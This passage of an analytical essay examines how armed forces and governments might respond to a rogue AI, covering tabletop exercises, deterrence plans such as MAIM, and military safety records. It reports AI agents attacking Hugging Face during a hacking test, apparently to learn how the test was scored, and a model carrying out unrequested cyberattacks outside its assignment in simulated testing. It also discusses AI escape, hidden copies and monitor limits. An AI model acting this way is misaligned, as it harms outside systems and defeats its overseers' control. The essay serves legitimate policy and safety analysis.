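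Players in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI once they knew they were facing one, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer found unpromising in a paper a month later. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy robots, while others feared that people would smash machines the country would need for its recovery. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

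The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would work. Only 50 people took part. Three of the four runs had 39 players in total, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and six were current or former officials. The fourth run had eleven officials and no analysts. Several military officers took part, but most of the serving government employees were civilians. The organisers changed details of the scenario between runs and settled the question of attribution themselves by revealing the culprit after a week.

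*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes another exercise built around the same uncertainty. Its players received unclear intelligence that a leading US AI company might have lost control of an AI system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI.

### What European officials struggled with

In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which the danger came from criminals using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's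 developer, so taking action meant admitting a mistake and harming a national champion.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. In this respect the model resembled an escaped rogue AI, although people still decided what it did.

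The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous FlowGPT was. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found the same gap in AI companies' published safety policies, which set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The paper warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. If an army had to wait for ministers to agree on what counts as a crisis, it would lose the hours when force was most likely to work.

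### What happened in 2026

The real incidents of 2026 were much smaller than these scenarios, but they give some idea of who responds first. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

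Two companies did most of the visible work of stopping the agents, and there is no public sign that any armed force took part. Soldiers would have had little to do, since OpenAI could shut its agents down itself. The slow attribution is more worrying. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find out what its agents had done, even though it had access to their records. If the agents had broken into a military network during a crisis over Taiwan, a government could easily have blamed the wrong country in that time.

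Axios reports that OpenAI now uses an AI "security guard" to monitor what its agents write as they reason, and that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown could work much faster than calling a general. But it depends on the company still controlling the computers, and it would not reach copies that an agent had hidden elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, found similar behaviour under safer conditions. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a cyberattack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment. The environment was simulated, so no outside system was at risk and nobody had to call for help. The result supports testing models before release,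 but it provides little evidence about how well anyone would stop such an attack in the real world.

Armed forces also have trouble protecting their own computers. In late November 2026, The Standard published a Reuters report, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, which said that unknown hackers had broken into a system that runs scores of Air Force applications. Some combine air-defence radar data from across North America, and others track bombs and missiles. The discovery of the breach led to disruption across the system, including a block on software updates. One source said investigators had called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen anything. The Air Force would not comment, and nobody has publicly blamed an AI. A force that is repairing its own networks has fewer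 people available to pursue a rogue AI.

### Who would be in charge in the United States

It is unclear who would lead the American response to a rogue AI. The company running it would probably act first, because it would have the records and be able to shut down its own servers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, helps the owners of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure defend themselves, but it generally cannot order them to shut anything down. The FBI investigates computer crime. Cyber Command defends military networks and can attack computers abroad, so it might have to find and disable any copies of the AI on foreign servers while civilians dealt with those in the United States.

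CISA has some practice at bringing these groups together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the federal government's first exercise on an AI-related attack, which CISA ran in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and business spent four hours working out how to share information about threats. The participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the defence contractor Palantir. CISA did not reveal what incident they simulated, but an official said the exercise dealt with current threats, which in 2024 did not include an AI spreading by itself around the world.

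On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no troops. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it and that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Pentagon. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will also look at how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches.

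Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says that the force's job is to coordinate the federal response to AI, and that it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. That could help in an emergency, since a dispute between agencies would quickly reach the president. But the director of national intelligence does not command soldiers, and nothing announced so far gives the force authority to shut down a data centre. Clayton's own office and the CIA also suffered an apparent cyberattack in November, according to a CNN report cited in Business Standard's *Hackers reportedly breach US Air Force's flagship cloud computing platform*, though officials said that no classified information was affected.

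In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study very advanced AI and propose policies for it. The committee would not command a response to a rogue AI. The president would still have to decide whether to use military force, probably on the advice of people who had never practised together for such a crisis.

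### Making a response affordable

Many of these options would hurt people as well as the AI. A government might refuse to shut down the internet for even a day if patients would die and food deliveries would stop. It could order a shutdown much sooner if hospitals, banks and food suppliers could operate offline for a week. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted backup systems for this reason, along with communications that a rogue AI could not intercept or fake.

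RAND researchers have included resilience in broader strategies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for putting it at the centre of national AI policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, however AI develops. A country that could ride out an attack would also have more time to find out who was responsible before retaliating.

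Resilience also protects against several kinds of attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defenders who could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also be safe from a criminal, hostile state or company that used one to seize power, though it acknowledges that this would be difficult. Backups might contain the same weaknesses as the systems they replaced, and a clever enough AI could look for the backups first.

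Limiting in advance what an AI system can do is cheaper than an armed response. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends controlling where companies and agencies use a system, what it can affect there and what they authorise it to do. Preventing an agent from renting servers or sending files to outside computers makes it harder for the agent to spread and leaves responders fewer places to search.

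These measures also add much less danger than a more powerful military AI would. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, total risk rose from 11% to 12% when military AI let the armed forces stop 30% of hostile AIs instead of 20%. If better backups achieved the same improvement, total risk would fall to 10%.

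## Using force or threats to stop dangerous AI from being built

Armed forces might do more good before a rogue AI exists, by stopping anyone from building it. In the earlier formula, that would lower p, the chance that a hostile AI appears. A data centre where engineers are still training a model is in a known location and cannot defend itself, but its owner can retaliate, with nuclear weapons if the owner is China or the United States.

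A state could decide on its own to threaten dangerous AI projects, or a group of states could agree on a limit and use force against anyone who broke it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known plan for states acting on their own judgement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the plan "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

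They argue that a state would see a rival close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might develop weapons that nobody could resist, such as a working missile shield or a way to find every nuclear submarine. If the rival lost control, the AI might kill everyone. The state would therefore try to disable the project before the rival finished it.

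The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI systems doing all the research needed to design the next generation of AI. Suppose one AI could do excellent research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. According to the paper, a recursion at full speed would likely lead to loss of control.

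A state that wanted to stop this could go through five stages:

1. **Spying.** It reads AI developers' messages and hacks their phones and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** It steals the model, corrupts its training or makes its chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattack.** It deletes code, or disables a data centre's cooling or the power plant nearby.
4. **Physical attack.** It strikes the data centre or its power plant.
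5. **Wider hostilities.** It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is tempting because training runs are unpredictable, so developers may blame a poor result on bad luck. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But a model trained on data that saboteurs had corrupted might still be powerful, and harder for its owners to control.

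*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to attack. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Large data centres stand above ground, where current defences cannot protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make it very hard to add chips later. Meanwhile, a rival could recruit an insider, sabotage the building work or threaten something else the owner valued. On this view, states don't need a treaty as long as they realise that a rival will disable any project that frightens it enough.

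The paper proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, so that the centres remain vulnerable to attack. This follows the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to attack first. States would also build data centres far from cities, explain what would provoke an attack, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services were harmless. The standoff is meant to last only until states can check on each other reliably.

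The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following MAIM threatens to attack before its rival finishes building the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore seems fair to judge MAIM by how well such efforts have worked.

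### Force behind an agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed attacks on data centres two years earlier, for a different purpose. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer clusters used for them. They would cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. Governments and armed forces would not be exempt. Countries in the agreement would track every AI chip sold, and if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

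Yudkowsky wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs. He later denied that he was suggesting nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign an agreement. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone, so he considers a nuclear war with survivors a smaller disaster. Readers who put the danger at a few per cent will find his position much harder to accept.

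The organisation he co-founded, MIRI, has since worked on the agreement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the plan is about verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

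An airstrike to enforce a treaty would differ in important ways from one to enforce a single state's wishes, even though the two might look the same from the ground. Under a treaty, everyone would know the limit beforehand, and it would apply to the attackers' own companies too. The evidence could come from inspectors rather than one government's spies. The other major powers would have agreed to the principle, so they would have less reason to defend the target. A third country would probably comply if Washington and Beijing jointly warned it to switch off a data centre, whereas China might prepare for war if Washington alone gave it the same warning.

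A treaty would not automatically make force legal, because it does not bind countries that haven't signed it. Yudkowsky's supporters and critics have argued about the precedent of Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. One commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the raid broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it. The UN Security Council could authorise an attack on a data centre, and agreement between the United States and China would remove two of the five possible vetoes.

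Enforcement would be hardest if China or the United States broke the agreement. Most of the difficulties with MAIM would then return, although the other side could at least cite inspection reports and a clear rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it, and Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a route to an enforceable one. The agreement could therefore follow MAIM, if the standoff lasted long enough for anyone to negotiate.

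### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state that wants to attack at the right moment has to know how far its rival's AI has advanced. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is possible. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its leading American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

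Spies would also have to watch many companies, some with several sites. The information they needed to judge a rival's progress would also help their own country catch up, so the rival would have a strong reason to hide it. Arnold adds that a state might spread false evidence that its AI was less advanced than it really was.

False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival starts a recursion. Spies notice a real one 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing is happening. The chances in a year are then

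real alarm: 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%
false alarm: 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%.

About two in three alarms would be false. A government that waited for more evidence would raise fewer false alarms, but it might miss the real recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that, in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. The first reply is only partly convincing. Governments would be nervous even without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage makes an error more likely to end in an attack and encourages companies to hide their work. The second reply depends on a forecast that nobody can check in advance.

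It is also unclear what a state should look for. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually. A company could automate a little more each month without ever doing anything that obviously justified an attack. Models also gain abilities after training, when developers connect them to new tools, in ways that even the developers can't fully predict. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable.

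Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague limit can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit by shutting down the American power grid. They consider thousands of AIs doing fully automated research a clear enough case to start with, and expect governments to work out the rest by talking to each other. But a government might not know whether one of its own companies had crossed the line, whereas a power outage would be obvious to everyone, including the attacker.

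Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular argument, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections yet need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips in data centres. These are easier to see than research, which is why Yudkowsky's plan and MIRI's treaty also focus on computing power. But this limit would also block many harmless uses of AI.

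### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a training run, the remaining chips would take about 12% longer to finish (1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12). Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from a copy made before the attack.

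Delays from repeated attacks would accumulate slowly. Suppose a project needs two years of work and a rival sets it back by three months every year. It would make nine months of progress a year and finish after about 32 months instead of 24. MIRI's essay reports a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, where American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects and both sides carried on more slowly. Spying, cyberattacks and even air strikes had not halted AI development in any game the essay's author had seen. These were only a few games, and their results depend on what the organisers assumed sabotage could do.

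Hitting all of a country's AI-related targets at once would require a very large attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he first made with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of such targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country under threat could make this harder still by spreading its AI training across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney also mention that it could hide data centres or put them underground, or move a project to another site after an attack.

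Hendrycks and Khoja have good answers to part of this. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide or bury. The supply of new chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A rival that dispersed or fortified its projects would have less money for research. They also argue that trying to do so would reveal the rival's intentions, although a state might fortify its data centres simply because others had threatened to attack them.

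Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that the threat of a MAIM attack gives a state little reason to obey, because a state that gives in loses its AI programme and the worst an attack can do is destroy it. The state might as well race and hope not to be caught. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods such as a recursion. A state that avoided those could keep its other AI projects and would have something to lose. This works only if the attacker can tell permitted research from forbidden research, which is the observation problem again.

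Even an eight-month delay might give researchers time to find a fault in a model or governments time to reach an agreement. But the delay could be wasted if the developers cut their safety testing to make up the lost time.

### The danger of starting a war

A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore tolerate American superintelligence rather than risk nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, China's threat to strike would not deter them.

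There are also reasons why China might never want to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that American superintelligence would be unlikely to leave China powerless if China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Chinese leaders might be happy to let the Americans do the expensive research and then steal the results, in which case sabotaging the research would only make China wait longer.

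In another chapter of the collection, James Fearon argues that very advanced AI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival. Submarines, decoys and unpredictable movements would still protect some of the rival's weapons, and the attacker could not rehearse the attack in realistic conditions. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion. However, Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A false belief that a rival is about to become invincible could cause a war as easily as a true one.

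Mueller adds that retaliating only against the attacker's own AI projects may not deter it. A country that was losing the race would willingly sacrifice its weak AI industry to destroy a stronger one. Retaliation would have to do more harm than that to deter it, which makes escalation more likely. Small, deniable sabotage is harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, although it usually does less damage.

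Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since an unexplained failure can still deter a state from racing. The attacker may be able to achieve its aims without attribution, but the victim would still look for someone to blame, and might even treat an accident at a data centre as an attack.

Their most general reply is that superintelligence would bring these dangers even without MAIM. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to watching a rival take over. They argue that clear warnings and a known sequence of responses would give everyone a chance to back down. Mazarr fears instead that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

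The formula shows how much added war risk would be acceptable. If threats against AI projects halved p in the starting example, total risk would fall from 11% to 5% × 0.8 + 3% = 7%. The threats would be worth making only if they added less than four percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic war. If they only delayed hostile AI and lowered p from 10% to 9%, that limit would fall to 0.8 points.

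### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

Nobody is known to have bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Mueller notes that states have already used or considered nearly all the methods in question, including assassination.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. The raid removed one route to a weapon but pushed Iraq towards another, a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered how far that programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the war began. Like Iraq, an AI developer might respond to an attack by moving its work to sites that are smaller and harder to detect.

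Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is a model for covert sabotage. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. It broke Iran's centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, and did not lead to open war. Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites, but American officials' estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In 2026, the United States was at war with Iran again. If preventive attacks mainly delay a programme, the attacker may have to keep repeating them.

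*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme. It held back, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since. A frightened government can overestimate how badly things will go if it does nothing.

These cases are more favourable to MAIM than an attack on China would be. Iraq and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nuclear programmes also depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce and can be tracked. A finished AI model is a set of files, so its owner can keep copies in several countries, and any surviving copy could run wherever there were enough chips.

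Data centres came under attack during the 2026 war with Iran. Amazon said in March that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work elsewhere. This confirms that data centres are easy to damage, even with drones, and that some of their work can be moved. The attacks are poor evidence about MAIM, because they were part of a wider war and not an attempt to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

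### Riding out the race

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller would rather make such attacks pointless. They call their plan "AGI Rideout". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. The plan borrows from the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once each knew that enough of its own weapons would survive one. The United States would make its AI industry able to survive sabotage and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces as those forces improved. It would neither try to slow AI down nor prioritize winning the race.

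Mueller's earlier chapter suggests how a country could become more resilient: it could shoot down missiles, hide or strengthen important sites, and keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries. These measures work even if nobody believes a threat. But the country has to pay for them in advance, and they may achieve little if they leave one weak point. Mueller also considers rewarding restraint, for example by sharing AI's benefits. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future in peace, and China's leaders might feel the same if they expected to lose the AI race completely.

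Mazarr proposes combining resilience with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. They would keep watching each other, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one country could take over. If that is right, there would be no obvious time for a MAIM attack and little reason for one.

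Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree because they think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance. They see a fortified data centre as a sign that its owner may be preparing for that. Fortifying data centres to calm a government's fears, as RAND's plan proposes, could therefore alarm its rivals.

Rideout is better at preventing a war over AI than at preventing a rogue AI. It would probably reduce m, because a country that can survive sabotage has less need to strike first. It does not directly reduce p, since a company inside a well-defended data centre could still lose control of its model. Those defences could also hinder outsiders who needed to shut the model down. Mazarr's version includes a broad effort to improve AI alignment and control, which would address the danger of losing control without bombing.

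## Whether military organisations handle dangerous technology well

Armed forces would add less danger of their own (m in the formula) if they were unusually careful with AI. Some people expect them to be, because soldiers test equipment before relying on it, practise using it under stress, and insist on knowing who is in command. The US Navy says it has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident. But US bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed more than once in the same period.

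### Two theories of accidents

High-reliability theory comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that wanted to know why some organisations that do dangerous work rarely fail. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Jets land about once a minute on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Serious accidents are still rare, even though most of the crew are barely out of their teens and many leave every year.

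The Berkeley group found several reasons. Leaders treated safety as part of the job, even when it slowed things down. Several people watched each landing, so one person's mistake seldom mattered. The crew trained constantly, partly because there were always newcomers to teach. Rank mattered less when the deck was busy, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if something looked wrong. People also reported their own mistakes. In an often-told story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman admitted losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a commendation the next day.

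Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step quickly triggers the next and the process is hard to pause. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system several small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even though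 they may be rare.

Perrow also thought that the usual remedies conflict, because operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, while everybody in a tightly coupled one must follow the procedure exactly. The Berkeley researchers replied, in effect, that carrier crews manage both by obeying the hierarchy in quiet periods and deferring to whoever knows most in busy ones.

The two sides disagree most about backups. Suppose each of two checks misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the same error only once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). But suppose a tenth of the misses have a cause that defeats both checks. The chance that both fail is then

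0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. A second check that shares the weaknesses of the first adds much less safety than it seems to. This is a particular problem for language models, because a model that checks its own work, or another copy's, will probably repeat many of the original mistakes.

The Berkeley group studied organisations that rarely failed and did not compare them with similar ones that failed often, so it could not show which habits kept failures rare. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has run safely for fifty years may not have had its accident yet.

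### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory. Money was plentiful, nobody doubted that an accident would be terrible, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war or unintended nuclear explosion. He then searched the archives for near misses.

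He found many. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile on schedule, although the Air Force had already put nuclear warheads on other missiles there. An observer in Moscow could have mistaken the test for an attack. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland. Part of its job was to monitor the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet strike. If the plane had hit the radar station, both would have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet strike.

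Sagan concluded that normal-accident theory explained this history better. He also said more than Perrow had about the interests of the people involved. Officers often hid near misses or blamed a junior colleague to protect their careers and budgets, and secrecy made this easier. As a result, the organisation learned less than it could have.

One can read the same near misses more optimistically, since none of them led to nuclear war. La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never claimed such organisations could avoid failure for ever. Sagan's finding about learning is harder to answer, because the case for military safety assumes that armed forces find and correct their mistakes.

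### The submarine safety programme

The best example of a military organisation learning from a disaster is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint burst and let in sea water. Before the submarine sailed, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found about 14% of those below standard, but nobody with the authority to keep it in port did so.

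The Navy set up SUBSAFE within the year. It covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the builder must produce written evidence that it meets the design, such as a measurement or test result, rather than rely on an engineer's opinion. SUBSAFE splits authority three ways: a programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, technical experts decide what is acceptable, and a safety office audits both. The manager can choose only among options the experts have approved, and a submarine without a certificate may not dive normally.

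Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board and had not completed safety certification. Better designs and navigation must explain some of the improvement, but so large a change is unlikely to be luck. In 2005, the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine returned to port.

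SUBSAFE depends on honest record-keeping. For more than thirty years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. A colleague noticed in 2017. No hull had failed, presumably because the Navy had designed in a margin of safety, but auditors had missed the fraud for three decades.

### Vincennes and Patriot

Two air-defence accidents are closer to what might go wrong with military AI, because in both, people relied on automation to judge an approaching object within minutes.

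On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. A sailor also reported a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

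The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had fitted the data to the attack they expected. This was true but slightly understated the system's part in the mistake. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

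In 2003, the Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April, false signals led another battery to track an Iraqi missile that did not exist. Its commanders ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired, hitting a US Navy jet and killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

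A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine Iraqi missile attacks that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets alongside nine real ones. The board found that Patriot relied too much on automatic operation and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

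Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compared the crews of Aegis and Patriot, which can both fire automatically, in *Army of None* (2018). By the time he studied them, Aegis crews chose their settings for each mission, wrote rules for how the system should treat each kind of threat, and tested those rules beforehand. They also kept a physical key turned off, which prevented the ship from firing, until somebody decided it might need to fire. Patriot crews in 2003 had mostly accepted the settings they were given.

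John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, thought the job needed more expertise after automation because the crew now had to notice when the system was wrong. The Army had cut training because the system seemed to do most of the work. Hawley later wrote that the improvements made after 2003 had faded as people left.

The Navy's better habits came partly from the *Vincennes* disaster, so the comparison partly supports both theories. A military organisation can learn to handle automation well, but the Army did not learn enough from the Navy's disaster to prevent its own fifteen years later. Scharre also points out that high reliability has always depended on people who can improvise when a procedure stops making sense. A fully autonomous weapon leaves no one to improvise when that happens.

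### Which conditions hold for AI models

A submarine hull keeps the same design for decades, so inspectors can compare each weld with a drawing, and last year's inspection still counts. The chatbots that armed forces use are harder to inspect because they have no equivalent drawing and their makers replace them every few months. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes inspection harder still by calling for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release.

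To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure (the general rule is three divided by the failure rate). If the model changes every three months and testing starts again each time, testers must run more than 300 trials a day, and the results are out of date when the next version arrives. The trials must also resemble real use, and no armed force can stage 30,000 realistic rehearsals of a war with China. An armed force could keep one version for several years, as it does with submarine parts, but it would then have an older model than its rivals, and the supplier might stop supporting that version.

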